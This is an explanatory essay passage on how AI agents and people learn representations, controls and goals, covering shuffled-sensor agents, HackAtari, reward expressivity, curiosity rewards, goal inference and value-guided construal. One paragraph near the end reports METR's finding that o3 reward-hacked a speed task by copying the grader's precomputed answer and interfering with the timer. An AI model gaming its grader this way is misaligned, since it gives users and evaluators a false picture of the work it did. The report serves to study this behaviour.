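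The previous action is included to help the copies identify what they are connected to. On a legged robot, many joint sensors have the same range and change in similar rhythms, but a reading that jumps whenever the robot bends its left knee probably comes from that knee. Users of the tactile chair learned in much the same way by moving the camera themselves.

In one test, the agent had to swing up a pole and balance it using five readings. Shuffling the readings cut an ordinary network's average score from 593 points to 38, while the average for Tang and Ha's agent barely changed, from 472 to 471. On a simulated four-legged robot, shuffling cut an ordinary network's score from 2,700 points to 232, while theirs scored 2,576 with shuffled inputs. In Pong, their agent saw the screen as a jumble of patches, which most people could not play from, and won with a perfect score of 21.

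Shuffling the parts during play was harder for the agent. The Pong agent still averaged 18 when the order changed every 500 steps, but it averaged −2 when the order changed every 200 steps and lost almost every point when it changed every 50. The method also failed when each part was a single pixel.

These agents had already learned the task and recognised familiar sensors in a new order, whereas somebody in a new environment must first find out what the signals mean. An agent may also lack a sensor it needs, as in the grid game where three cells produced the same reading. In *Value Driven Representation for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Keramati and Brunskill, 2019), the agent asks its designer for help with this. The program treats each observation as if it came from two different situations, relabels its past experience accordingly, and estimates how much better it could do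 if it could tell them apart. It then proposes the split with the largest estimated improvement. In a small maze, the program found that one reading came from two places that required different moves, and it learned the best route once it could distinguish them. The "designer" in these tests was a program, so how well a human engineer could act on such requests remains an open question.

### Easier versions of familiar games

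A small change to the picture can ruin an agent's performance even when every sensor stays in place. Tang and Ha replaced the grass in a driving game with various images. Their agent's score fell from 801 to between 171 and 661, depending on the image. The score of the earlier agent they had based it on fell from 901 to below zero with every image.

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked for such failures across Atari games. Their collection, HackAtari, contains more than 200 altered games, made by overwriting values in the console's memory while the game runs. Most changes make a game easier or should not affect its difficulty. The agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original games and received no further training. The human study covered 15 games and used data from 128 people. Each person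 practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and the altered version for 15 minutes each.

| Game and change | DQN | IMPALA, an agent with a larger image network | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still while the ball approaches the player | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no attackers | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
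| Boxing: player's figure turned red | 92 → −2 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved by three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

People improved on 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learned from pixels, lost more than half its score on 10 of them.

In Pong, for example, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so the paddle's position is nearly as informative as the ball's. Delfosse's group had found in earlier work that agents learn to rely on the opponent's paddle. When the opponent stops moving, such an agent can no longer use the paddle to follow the ball, even though the ball is still visible.

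Giving agents a description of the objects on the screen helped only partly. These agents were mostly unaffected by colour changes, but many still failed when the rules changed. The most robust agent, which uses a small decision tree to choose its actions, lost less than 30 percent of its performance on nine of the 15 games.

The paper's title claims more than these results support. People always played the altered game last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, and could keep learning as they played, while the agents' weights were frozen. Many people also started from a very low score, and DQN still outscored people in the altered Space Invaders, 475 to 287. In Kangaroo, the agents had learned to collect points by fighting monkeys rather than by rescuing the young kangaroo, so their collapse had as much to do with their goal as with their perception of the screen. The study does establish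 that we can infer little from a high score in one version of a game about which features of the screen an agent is using.

### A new thumb and a reversed bicycle

People can also learn to use controls that none of their ancestors had. The Third Thumb, designed by Dani Clode, is a robotic finger worn on the little-finger side of the right hand. *Intrinsic somatosensory feedback supports motor control and learning* explains that wearers swing it sideways by pressing with the left big toe and bend it by pressing with the right. Its position is proportional to the pressure, so wearers can feel in their toes how far they are moving it.

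Clode, Dowdall and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating initial usability of a hand augmentation device*, tested the thumb on a large and varied group of members of the public, because age, body and ability can affect how well people use such a device. Almost all of them could move objects with it within minutes. The trial covered only first use on simple tasks, so it did not measure skilled use.

The wearers had never moved a thumb with their toes before, so they had to learn a new mapping from movements to effects. Psychologists distinguish this kind of learning from adjusting an existing mapping. For example, someone who puts on prism glasses that shift the view sideways will at first reach to one side of a cup. They correct their reach a little after each miss, and within a few dozen attempts they are accurate again. When they take the glasses off, they miss on the opposite side, which suggests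 that the brain has altered the existing mapping rather than added another.

People can adjust a familiar mapping only while their habitual corrections point roughly the right way. If a computer rotates a cursor's movement by 30 degrees, a habitual correction of 1 cm still brings the cursor about 0.87 cm closer to the target. If the computer swaps left and right, habitual sideways corrections move the cursor further away. In 2021 Christopher Yang, Noah Cowan and Adrian Haith compared the two kinds of change by having people follow a moving target with a cursor. People improved under both, but the reversal produced little of the after-effect expected from adjusting an existing mapping, so they had apparently learned a new mapping.

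This may explain why reversing the arrow keys in the disguised game slowed people by only about a minute. Players have time to apply a rule like "press the opposite key", but riders don't when a bicycle steers left as they turn the handlebars right. Tang and Ha cite this bicycle as a case that takes months to master. Combining several changes can make a game very hard even for experts. Dubey and colleagues made a fully disguised version that also reversed gravity and assigned the keys at random, and they found it extremely hard to finish despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times.

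### How an agent groups actions into skills

A person who has learned to use a ladder no longer thinks about single key presses. Reinforcement learning researchers usually describe a skill like this as an option, a concept that Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced in 1999. An option has three parts: the states in which it can start, a policy that picks the basic actions while it runs, and a rule for when it stops.

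In the grid game, one option could be "go ↑ until something blocks the way" and another "go → until something blocks the way". The first takes the agent from the start to (1,3), and the second takes it from there to the +1 cell, so the agent makes two choices instead of five. Q-learning treats each option as a single action. If an option runs for k steps, the program adds up the discounted reward along the way and multiplies the value of the state where the option ends by γᵏ instead of γ. An agent that repeats the shortest route needs five successful runs before any value reaches the start if it uses basic actions, but only two if it uses these options.

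Options can also hinder an agent. If its only moves continued until something blocked them, it could never stop in (2,3), even if the goal were there.

The designer can write the options by hand, but agents can also find them. In 2001, Amy McGovern and Andrew Barto proposed that an agent should look for places that appear on its successful routes but not on its failed ones, such as a doorway between two rooms, and learn an option for getting to each. This method requires the agent to have already succeeded some of the time.

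A method that Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues published in 2018 needs no reward from the task at all:

1. At the start of each episode, the program draws a number z at random, for example from 1 to 50.
2. The agent acts, with z as an additional input.
3. A second network sees the resulting states and estimates which number the program drew.
4. The agent receives log q(z | s) − log p(z) as its reward, where q is the probability that the second network gave to the correct number and p is the probability of drawing it, here 1/50.
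5. Both networks learn from the result, and the cycle repeats.

The reward is 0 when the second network can do no better than chance, and log 50, or about 3.9, when it is certain and correct. The agent therefore gets the most reward by doing something recognisably different for every number. In simulation, a two-legged cheetah learned to run forwards, run backwards and turn somersaults, although nobody had set these behaviours as goals.

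This method can produce behaviours that are easy to tell apart but useless, such as fifty ways of standing still that the sensors can distinguish. In one case, Eysenbach and colleagues dealt with this by giving the second network only the position of the body, which led a simulated four-legged robot to travel to different places. That worked because the designers already knew that moving about was what mattered.

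### Inferring the controls from video

The internet holds enormous amounts of video of people playing games and using tools, but hardly any of it records which buttons they pressed. One solution is to pay people to record a sample that includes their actions. In 2022, OpenAI trained a network on about 2,000 hours of Minecraft video recorded with contractors' key presses and mouse movements. The network learned to infer each action from the frames before and after it, and then labelled 70,000 hours of video that had no record of the actions.

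Latent-action models do without the labelled sample at first. "Latent" means that the actions are not in the data and the model has to make them up:

1. An encoder looks at the frames so far and the next frame, and compresses the difference into a small code, for example a number from 1 to 8.
2. A predictor receives the frames so far and the code, but not the next frame, and tries to produce that frame.
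3. The error in the prediction trains both networks.

A number from 1 to 8 carries three bits, far too few to describe a picture, so the encoder can reduce the error only by using them for what the earlier frames don't determine. In a platform game, the earlier frames determine most of what happens next, such as the scenery and the arc of a fall. The player's actions are the main exception, so one code comes to stand for a step to the right and another for a jump.

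Google DeepMind's Genie, presented in 2024, learned eight such codes from about 30,000 hours of platform-game video. A person could then steer the generated pictures by choosing codes, and each code had much the same effect in different scenes. The codes have no names, so an agent still has to match them to real buttons to play a real game. With 200 labelled examples from an expert, an agent using the codes did as well in one game as an agent trained on the true actions.

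The inference breaks down when something other than the player is unpredictable. If people walk past in the background or the camera shakes, the code may describe that movement instead of the player's action. Alexander Nikulin and colleagues tested this in 2025 by adding moving distractions to videos of simulated robots. The codes became much less useful, but labelling as little as 2.5 percent of the data with the true actions made the resulting agents about four times better on average. The model can learn from a few labels which changes count as actions, which it can't learn from the pictures alone. The designer also sets the number of codes, and the players in the source videos already knew what the buttons do.

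### Working out the buttons during play

Tang and Ha's agents could cope with shuffled inputs but not with shuffled actions. An agent receives signals whether or not it does anything, but the effect of a button can be seen only when somebody presses it. Tang and Ha note that an agent able to handle shuffled actions would need feedback from the environment about every action.

An agent can learn from that feedback "in context", adapting to the record of what has just happened while its network's weights stay fixed. In 2022 Michael Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network on the complete learning histories of many reinforcement learning agents, from poor early attempts to good play. The network had learned to continue the pattern of improvement in those histories, so when it was given a new task of the same family and its own growing history, it improved from one episode to the next.

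That network still had one output for each action, so the number and meaning of the actions were fixed. Viacheslav Sinii and colleagues removed this restriction in 2023. In their version, each action is labelled with a random list of numbers, and the labels change throughout training. The network receives the labels of the available actions, outputs its own list of numbers, and takes the action whose label is closest. Because the labels keep changing, the network can't memorise what each one does. It has to try actions and use the results in its history to choose between them. It then handled new sets of actions, including larger ones, though only in choices between slot machines and in small grid worlds.

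Language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text and often images, can do something similar without special training. A model given five unlabelled buttons can press each in turn, compare the screen before and after, note that button 3 moved the blue square up, and use the note later. Its training data helps a lot, since most games that people have written about have a way to move up. This procedure is less reliable when a button works only in certain situations, such as beside a door. If one press has no visible effect, the model has to work out whether the button never works or works only in other situations.

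### Screen, keyboard, mouse and text

Many agents of 2025 and 2026 avoid having to learn new controls by using the same ones everywhere. Google DeepMind's SIMA, introduced in 2024, takes the screen image and a typed instruction as input and plays a range of commercial video games through keyboard and mouse. In October 2024, Anthropic released a model that operates a computer in the same way, and OpenAI followed with Operator in January 2025.

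Such an agent depends on a harness, the software around a language model that feeds it observations, keeps its memory, gives it tools and carries out its actions. The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the instruction. The model outputs a command, such as to click a certain point or type a line of text. The harness executes the command, takes another screenshot and repeats this cycle until the model signals that it has finished or the run reaches a limit.

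This saves the designer a good deal of work, because nobody has to choose separate features for a spreadsheet and a map, or list the legal actions of each program. It is close to the single interface that Konidaris imagined for a robot, except that the input comes from a screen instead of cameras, and the output controls a mouse instead of joints.

An agent that clicks on a screen of 1,024 × 768 pixels has 786,432 places to choose from, compared with the 18 joystick combinations of an Atari console. A button of 100 × 30 pixels covers about one point in 260, so an agent clicking at random would need about 260 attempts on average to press it once, and filling in a form takes dozens of correct clicks in order. Models can do this because they recognise the buttons. Software companies design their programs for people, with words on the buttons, a cross for closing a window, and similar things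 in similar places. Dubey and colleagues hid cues of this kind in their experiment. A model that has learned from human text and pictures shares many of the priors that the cues rely on, so we can't infer from its success with ordinary software how well it would do on a screen without those cues.

Whoever builds the harness chooses its timing, the size of the images, how many earlier screenshots the model sees, and which commands it can use. The model can't see an animation that plays between two screenshots, just as the first version of DQN couldn't see the blinking lasers in Space Invaders. A game that doesn't wait for input may end before the model responds. Shrinking the image can make small print illegible. If no command holds a key down, the model can't play a game that requires it, however well it understands the controls.

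Some harnesses add a text list of the buttons and fields on a web page, or turn a game's screen into a grid of numbers. Both can make the task easier, but a person has again decided what the objects are, and a person still supplies the goal in the typed instruction.

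## Working out what the goal is

An agent can learn what its buttons do by pressing them, but it can't learn what to aim for that way. If the designer of the grid game removed the +1 and −1 rewards, then however long the agent explored the eleven cells, every entry in its Q-learning table would stay at 0, because each update would combine an old value of 0, a reward of 0 and a best next value of 0.

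Without rewards, the grid agent could still learn the transition rule and plan a route to any cell, but it would have no reason to prefer (4,3), which used to bring +1, to (4,2), which used to bring −1. Rats that explore a maze without reward also pick up knowledge that helps them later, which psychologists call latent learning. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) claims the first explicit evidence of the same effect in language models.

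Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, considered three ways to give an agent a goal. A designer can build the goal in, which limits the agent to that goal. A designer can explain it in words, which works for people but not for dogs, though language models have since made this practical. They chose the third way, in which the agent receives a signal for how good its current situation is. They also pointed out that a universe has no notion of reward for particular agents. Reward is an interpretation of what happens, and in people the body supplies it, for example as pain on touching something hot. An agent with complete control over its own reward could give itself the maximum forever, so something outside its control has to determine the reward.

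### Goals that a reward cannot express

The reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton stated in 2004, holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward the agent receives over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out what conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold, but neither affirms nor refutes it. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward function cannot represent outcomes that can't be ranked against each other or values that can't be traded off. A hospital that thinks no amount of money saved could make up for a death would have trouble writing its goal as a reward function.

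Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that even some much simpler goals cannot be expressed with a Markov reward, one that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state.

One of their examples has two states and two actions. In a version that is easy to check by hand, a lamp alternates between red and green, starting with red, whatever the agent does. At each step the agent presses the left or right button. The designer wants it to use one button for red and the other for green, and doesn't mind which is which. Let the rewards on red be a for left and b for right, and the rewards on green be c for left and d for right.

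| Button on red | Button on green | Acceptable? | Discounted reward for one red and one green step |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | right | yes | a + γd |
| right | left | yes | b + γc |
| left | left | no | a + γc |
| right | right | no | b + γd |

Together, the two acceptable policies earn a + b + γ(c + d), and so do the two unacceptable ones. The designer therefore can't pick numbers that make both acceptable policies earn more than both unacceptable ones, because the acceptable pair's total would then have to be larger.

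The designer can make the task expressible by adding the last button pressed to the state and rewarding the agent for switching. So the limit depends on what the state contains, and a designer who wants a simple reward may have to change the representation. The same goes for "always move in the same direction" on a grid, another task that Abel and colleagues give as inexpressible. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a different kind of example, in which no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only best policy. If the three moves earn the same reward, playing rock every time is just as good.

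Tasks that no reward function can express turned up in nearly every setting that Abel and colleagues tested. The tasks were randomly drawn sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. Abel and colleagues also found an efficient method that constructs a suitable reward function if one exists and reports when none does. A further result is that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward function works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will end up in may therefore be unable to write the reward in advance.

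### Whether reward is enough

In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed a larger claim, known as "reward is enough", that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. A squirrel that gets its reward from food has to recognise nuts, climb, remember where it buried them and deal with rivals. On this view, one simple reward in a rich environment could produce perception, movement, memory and social skills together.

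Silver and colleagues think that a single reward number can represent a weighted mix of objectives, and they regard methods that keep the objectives apart as solutions to special cases. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes that. Keeping objectives apart helps when priorities change. A delivery robot that learned from "speed minus twice the damage" has no separate estimates of speed and damage, so if its owner starts to care more about damage, it has to relearn how to value its actions. *Reward is not enough* (2022) goes further and argues that reward maximisation neither explains what we observe in intelligent beings nor provides a useful framework for studying them.

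The claim is hard to test because it concerns what a powerful enough learner would do in a rich enough environment. It also assumes that the reward already exists, as the squirrel's hunger does from birth. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) notes that for people, it isn't even obvious what the reward signal is based on.

### How people invent goals

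Children don't seem to wait for a reward. Chu and Schulz (2023), in *Not Playing by the Rules*, asked 38 four- and five-year-olds to fetch a pencil or a box of stickers, once as a favour and once as a game. Some pencils were in a cup on a low desk, while others hung on the wall, the highest of which a child could reach only by jumping. The stickers were in the middle of a spiral of dots on the carpet, which a child could follow or walk straight across.

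In Chu and Schulz's study, 18 percent of the children did more work than they needed to when they were helping, compared with 66 percent when they were playing. Their actions during play were still purposeful. All 13 children who went for a pencil on the wall reached straight up for it, and 11 of the 12 who took a roundabout way to the stickers kept to the spiral. Chu and Schulz conclude that children at play change the goal and then pursue the new one efficiently.

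A second experiment, on searching, had the same result. In one task, children could look for a ball in one drawer or among twelve. In another, they could look for a musical button on a toy with two buttons or on one with eight. About a quarter of the four- and five-year-olds chose the larger search when they needed the object for something, compared with 60 percent in play (75 percent when the experimenters repeated the study). Most of those who chose the larger search in play could say that the smaller one was easier. Three-year-olds often chose the larger search either way, and could not reliably say which was easier.

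The experimenters had supplied both the target and the tempting detours, so these children modified a goal more than they invented one. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, a preprint that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025, gave people more freedom. Online participants explored a simulated child's bedroom full of toys and made up a single-player game with a scoring system, which took them 44 minutes on average. The team ended up with 98 games and translated each by hand into a short program that reads a record of what the player did and returns a score. A program for throwing balls into a bin looks for this sequence:

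1. The player holds a ball.
2. The ball moves while the player is not holding it.
3. The ball comes to rest in the bin.

Every completed sequence adds a point. Written this way, a goal consists of parts that people can reuse. Swapping the bin for the desk, or requiring the player to stand on the rug, makes a new game. The five most common parts made up almost half of all the parts in the 98 games, yet half of the 126 different parts appeared only once. People also relied on their knowledge of how objects behave. They threw balls and stacked blocks, and a few threw blocks, but nobody tried to stack balls.

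The team then built a program that invents games. It randomly damaged the human games to produce many bad ones, then learned to score games on 89 features so that the originals scored higher. Starting from simple games, it repeatedly made random changes and kept the best game of each kind. A hundred people rated the games without knowing where they came from. Ratings did not differ significantly between generated games and human games of the same kind. Generated games of kinds with no human example seemed less human-like and less fun, often because their parts didn't belong together. One example was throwing a golf ball and then placing a block for no apparent reason.

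Davidson and colleagues make a good case that people assemble goals from familiar parts. Their program is weaker evidence that a machine can do the same, because they wrote the language, chose the features and decided what counted as a different kind of game. They also doubt that such a program could represent a goal like doing well in school.

People can invent a goal by deciding that an arbitrary picture counts as success, and can learn from that picture as they would from a reward, but *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that they learn less well this way. Inventing a goal can still help, Junyi Chu, Joshua Tenenbaum and Laura Schulz argue in a 2024 article (abstract reproduced in *Setting up goals, even unproductive or unuseful ones, can help*). Even a foolish goal gives thinking some structure, because people can check whether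 a plan would achieve it, and the plans they find may turn out to be useful for something else.

### Curiosity rewards

Researchers have tried to give machines something similar by rewarding them for surprise. A common version works like this:

1. A network predicts the next observation from the current one and the agent's action.
2. The agent acts and receives the real observation.
3. The agent's reward is the squared difference between the two.
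4. The network trains on the result, so the same event brings less reward next time.

Suppose a switch always turns on a lamp, and the network codes the lamp as 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. If the first prediction is 0.5, the agent gets a reward of 0.25. After a few presses, the prediction is close to 1 and the reward is close to 0, so other parts of the environment become more attractive.

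Now suppose the lamp comes on at random, half the time. The best possible prediction is 0.5, so the reward stays at 0.25 forever and the agent keeps flipping the switch. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Yuri Burda and colleagues demonstrated it in 2018 by putting a television in a simulated maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. Curious agents then took far longer to learn the way to the goal.

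One remedy is to predict only the features of the picture that help to identify the agent's last action. This filters out leaves moving in the wind, but not the television, because the agent changes the channel. In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed another remedy, which is to reward improvement in the prediction instead of the error. For the random lamp, the error is 0.25 both before and after training, so the reward is 0. Improvement is hard to measure reliably in a complicated environment, where errors go up and down for many reasons.

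Burda's group also found that agents could make progress in many Atari games with curiosity as their only reward. This probably worked partly because the designers made the games for curious people, rewarding good play with new scenes and sending players who lost back to the familiar opening. In an office or a kitchen, the most surprising outcome is rarely the one people want, so curiosity is a poorer guide to the goal.

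Psychologists have proposed similar motives for people. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) cites evidence that people seek out information and are drawn to what looks new. Chu and Schulz doubt that such motives explain play, even in tasks as simple as theirs. For example, a child who walks round the same spiral for the fifth time learns very little about it.

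### Agents that set their own goals

Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, call an agent autotelic if it sets its own goals and learns to achieve them using its own learning signals. One of the systems they discuss, DECSTR, controls a simulated robot arm with three blocks on a table:

1. The designers describe any arrangement of the blocks by nine yes-or-no facts: whether each of the three pairs is close together, and whether each block is on top of each of the others.
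2. The agent moves the blocks about and records the arrangements it comes across.
3. It picks one of these as its goal, favouring those at which it is improving fastest.
4. It tries to produce that arrangement, and the program rewards it when the facts match.
5. It also uses failed attempts as practice for whatever arrangement they happened to produce.

Nine facts allow 512 combinations, of which about 35 are physically possible. The agent chose for itself the order in which to attempt these, and it learned to build towers and pyramids. But its designers had fixed the set of possible goals by choosing the facts. The agent could not decide to sort the blocks by colour or push one off the table, because no combination of the nine facts describes either.

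Language removes this boundary because a language model can put almost any goal into words. *TerraLingua* (2026) placed language-model agents in a shared world and told them that they had no set goal and could choose their own. The same prompt included suggestions to explore, survive, cooperate, compete, fight and uncover the world's hidden mechanics, so an agent that set out to explore may only have been following a suggestion. The experimenters therefore also ran a version without this paragraph of the prompt.

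Models also seem to choose differently from people when given the same options. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared several models with 175 people. In each round, the player picked one of six potions to make and then a series of ingredients. The reported differences are a reason not to use a model as a stand-in for human choices, but the experimenters had again written the list of goals. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that people and language models also differ when they come up with their own tasks, and points out that people's goals express stable personal values, such as security, achievement or benevolence.

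### Language models that write the reward

If a person already knows the goal and can put it into words, a language model can do the work of turning it into a reward. In 2023 a team led by researchers at NVIDIA and the University of Pennsylvania presented Eureka, which used GPT-4 for this:

1. The model receives the simulator's source code and a description of the task, such as spinning a pen in a robot hand.
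2. It writes 16 different reward functions as program code.
3. Reinforcement learning trains an agent with each of them.
4. A measure of success picks the best agent, and the model receives a summary of how each part of that agent's reward changed during training.
5. The model writes improved versions, and the cycle repeats.

Recognising success is often easier than writing a reward that leads an agent to it step by step. Eureka wrote such rewards for 29 simulated tasks, using measures of success written by people, and its rewards beat those of human experts on 83 percent of the tasks.

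In 2025, Franklin Cardenoso and Wouter Caarls presented LEARN-Opt, which needs neither that measure nor the source code. It derives its own measure from a description of the system and the task. Their results varied a lot and a typical attempt failed, so the method needs many runs to find a good reward.

*Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) applies the idea to physical puzzles and billiards. A language model translates a goal into a program made of true-or-false conditions. If the program doesn't run, the model retries with the error message, up to a fixed limit. The program checks whether a shot succeeded and also awards partial credit equal to the share of conditions that are true. One goal is to pot the 9-ball in the lower left pocket without touching a cushion. If the program had one condition for the pocket and one for the cushion, a shot that missed every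 ball and stopped short of the cushion would earn half the credit. The shot would still count as a failure, but an agent learning only from partial credit would initially be rewarded for doing very little.

### Inferring what somebody else had in mind

A person playing an unexplained puzzle game can decide to visit every corner of the screen, do it efficiently, and never finish the first level. To finish it, the player has to infer the goal the game's maker intended. Curiosity and self-set goals can help by leading the player to explore more of the game, but neither determines which of the many possible goals is the intended one. ARC-AGI-3 puts players in this position by hiding the conditions for winning.

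Inference is easier when somebody demonstrates. In *Causality in the human niche* (2025), goals consist of sub-goals and relations between things, and the review cites a model of this kind that captures much of how people read each other's goals from their actions. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, tested whether a program could do it. They had people invent 394 goals for a game in which the player launches a ball among bins, magnets and portals, and demonstrate each goal with at least six shots. The program then had to say which of several goals a set of shots belonged to:

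1. For each candidate goal, it works out the score of every possible shot, with 100 strengths and 360 angles.
2. It converts the scores into probabilities, so that high-scoring shots and their near misses are the most likely.
3. It multiplies the probabilities of the demonstrated shots and picks the goal with the highest result.

If each of six shots is twice as likely under one goal as under another, the evidence favours the first by 2⁶, or 64 to 1. The program did clearly better than chance with two to eight candidate goals, though it made many mistakes. It also had considerable help from a perfect simulator, a short list that contained the right answer, and the assumption that people were trying to score as well as they could.

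A player alone with a new game has no demonstrations or list of goals, so they have to infer the goal from how the game looks and reacts. A key suggests a door because somebody presumably drew it for a purpose, and Dubey's experiment showed that people are much slower without such hints. A level that suddenly ends is also strong evidence, but it is ambiguous. If it ended when the player stood on a blue square with three coins, the cause could have been the square, the coins or both, and the player can only find out which by trying again.

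An agent that learns from reward faces the same ambiguity and may adopt a goal nobody intended. In 2021 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a platform game in which a coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. Reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand side had earned the same reward during training, so the agents could not tell which of the two their designers meant.

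Language models can also pursue a high score on a task instead of the task itself. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had done this when asked to make a program run faster. In one run, the model found the correct answer that the grading software had already computed, returned it as its own, and interfered with the timer. When METR asked o3 whether such behaviour was in line with the user's intentions, it answered no ten times out of ten, so the problem wasn't a failure to infer what the user wanted.

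## Choosing what to represent and what to ignore

A person or machine that knows its goal still has to decide which features of the situation matter for reaching it. Someone crossing a room to answer the phone can see the coffee table, the pattern on the rug and the colour of the curtains, but only the table affects the route. Someone choosing cushions for the same room can ignore the table but has to consider the curtains. Looking at the room more closely won't settle which details to keep, because that depends on the goal.

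### The frame problem

John McCarthy, who posed the domino puzzle, met a narrow version of this difficulty in 1969, when he and Patrick Hayes tried to describe actions in formal logic. The statement "painting a block red makes it red" doesn't imply that the block stays where it is. A program can't conclude that unless somebody adds it as a separate statement. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, a program could need almost 100,000 extra statements, each specifying that a particular action leaves a particular fact unchanged. This was the original frame problem, and logicians have since found compact ways to express that facts persist unless something changes them.

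Philosophers use the name "frame problem" more broadly, for the problem of telling what matters without first examining everything. In a story by Daniel Dennett, a robot has to fetch its spare battery from a room that contains a bomb. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, so when the robot pulls the wagon out, the bomb comes too. The designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions before it moves. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant ones, and runs out of time while it is still listing the irrelevant ones.

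*Analogy making as amortised model construction* (Nagy, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues that choosing what to represent is hard because nothing limits in advance what a model has to include. In principle, anything could be relevant to anything else. The engineer who builds a robot vacuum cleaner makes the choice for the robot by designing it to reason about obstacles, dirt and a charging dock. People encounter too many different situations for anyone to make the choice for them.

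### Value-guided construal

A construal is a simplified model of a situation, built for the task at hand, that leaves out what doesn't matter to it. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, a preprint that *Nature* published in 2022, proposed that people choose the construal whose usefulness exceeds its mental cost by the most. Their model calculates this as follows:

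1. Pick some of the causes and effects in the situation. In a maze, each obstacle is one, because moving into it leaves the player in the same place.
2. Work out the best plan as if only those existed.
3. Follow that plan in the real maze and add up the result, which is the construal's utility, U.
4. Subtract 1 for every cause and effect in the construal.

The value of a construal c is U(π_c) − |c|, where π_c is the plan made using the simplified maze, U(π_c) is that plan's score in the real maze, and |c| is the number of items in c.

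A small maze with three obstacles, A, B and C, shows how the sums work:

| Row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | | | | | | | |
| 2 | start | | | A | | | goal |
| 1 | | | | B | | | C |

As in Ho and colleagues' model, the player loses 1 point per step until reaching the goal, and the discount factor is 0.99. A plan is a fixed rule, so a player who meets an obstacle that the plan left out pushes against it forever, for a total discounted loss of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 points.

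| Obstacles included | What happens | Utility | Mental cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | the player goes straight ahead and gets stuck at A | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| A | the routes above and below A look equally good, and the player who goes below gets stuck at B | −53.9 | 1 | −54.9 |
| A and B | the player goes above A and arrives in eight moves | −7.7 | 2 | −9.7 |
| A, B and C | the same | −7.7 | 3 | −10.7 |

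The other four combinations omit A or B and score below −50, so the best construal contains A and B. The best route never goes near B, but the player has to take B into account to choose it. C makes no difference, and including it lowers the score by a point. Ho and colleagues allowed for some randomness by making the probability of a construal proportional to e^(value/0.1). The one-point gap makes the best construal about 22,000 times as likely as the one that also includes C.

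### What people notice and remember

To test the model, Ho and colleagues had 161 people steer a dot through 12 mazes with seven obstacles each. The program evaluated all 128 construals that seven obstacles allow. After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The experimenters then divided the 84 obstacles into two groups, once by whether the model predicted that people would include them and once by whether their average awareness rating was in the upper half of the scale. The two divisions agreed much better than chance, with a correlation of 0.52.

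To test whether people simply remember whatever is close to their path, another experiment used mazes with obstacles that, like B, affected the choice of route but lay far from it. This time, 78 participants saw two obstacles and had to say which one had been in the maze. The model predicted both how accurate they were and how confident they felt.

Two further groups did not have to plan. In one, 88 people looked at the same patterns for as long as the original participants had, but for an unrelated task. In the other, 80 people followed a marked trail along a route that an earlier participant had taken. Their answers did not fully account for what the planners remembered, and the model explained part of what was left. In another version, obstacles stayed hidden until the participant moved the mouse over them, so the experimenters could record which ones people inspected while planning. The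 model again predicted their choices. Ho and colleagues also compared the model with ten other possible influences, such as distance from the route and the side effects of ordinary search. The model was the most or second most important predictor on all nine measures.

These experiments are good evidence that planning affects what people attend to, but a correlation of 0.52 is too weak to support Ho and colleagues' claim that people balance simplicity and usefulness "optimally". The mazes were also simple and fully visible. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies the same idea to driving, where a construal that contains only the car ahead is simple but could lead to a crash with a car in the passing lane.

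More seriously, the model doesn't explain how anyone finds the best construal. To score a construal, the program has to test the resulting plan in the complete maze, and it does this 128 times. Someone who could do that wouldn't need to simplify. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they describe what a good choice looks like and leave the process of making it for later work.

### Paying for the model as well

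Nagy and colleagues include the effort of building the model in the calculation. They write the aim as:

M* = argmax E[R | π_M, W], subject to C_s(M) + C_c(M, W) ≤ C_max

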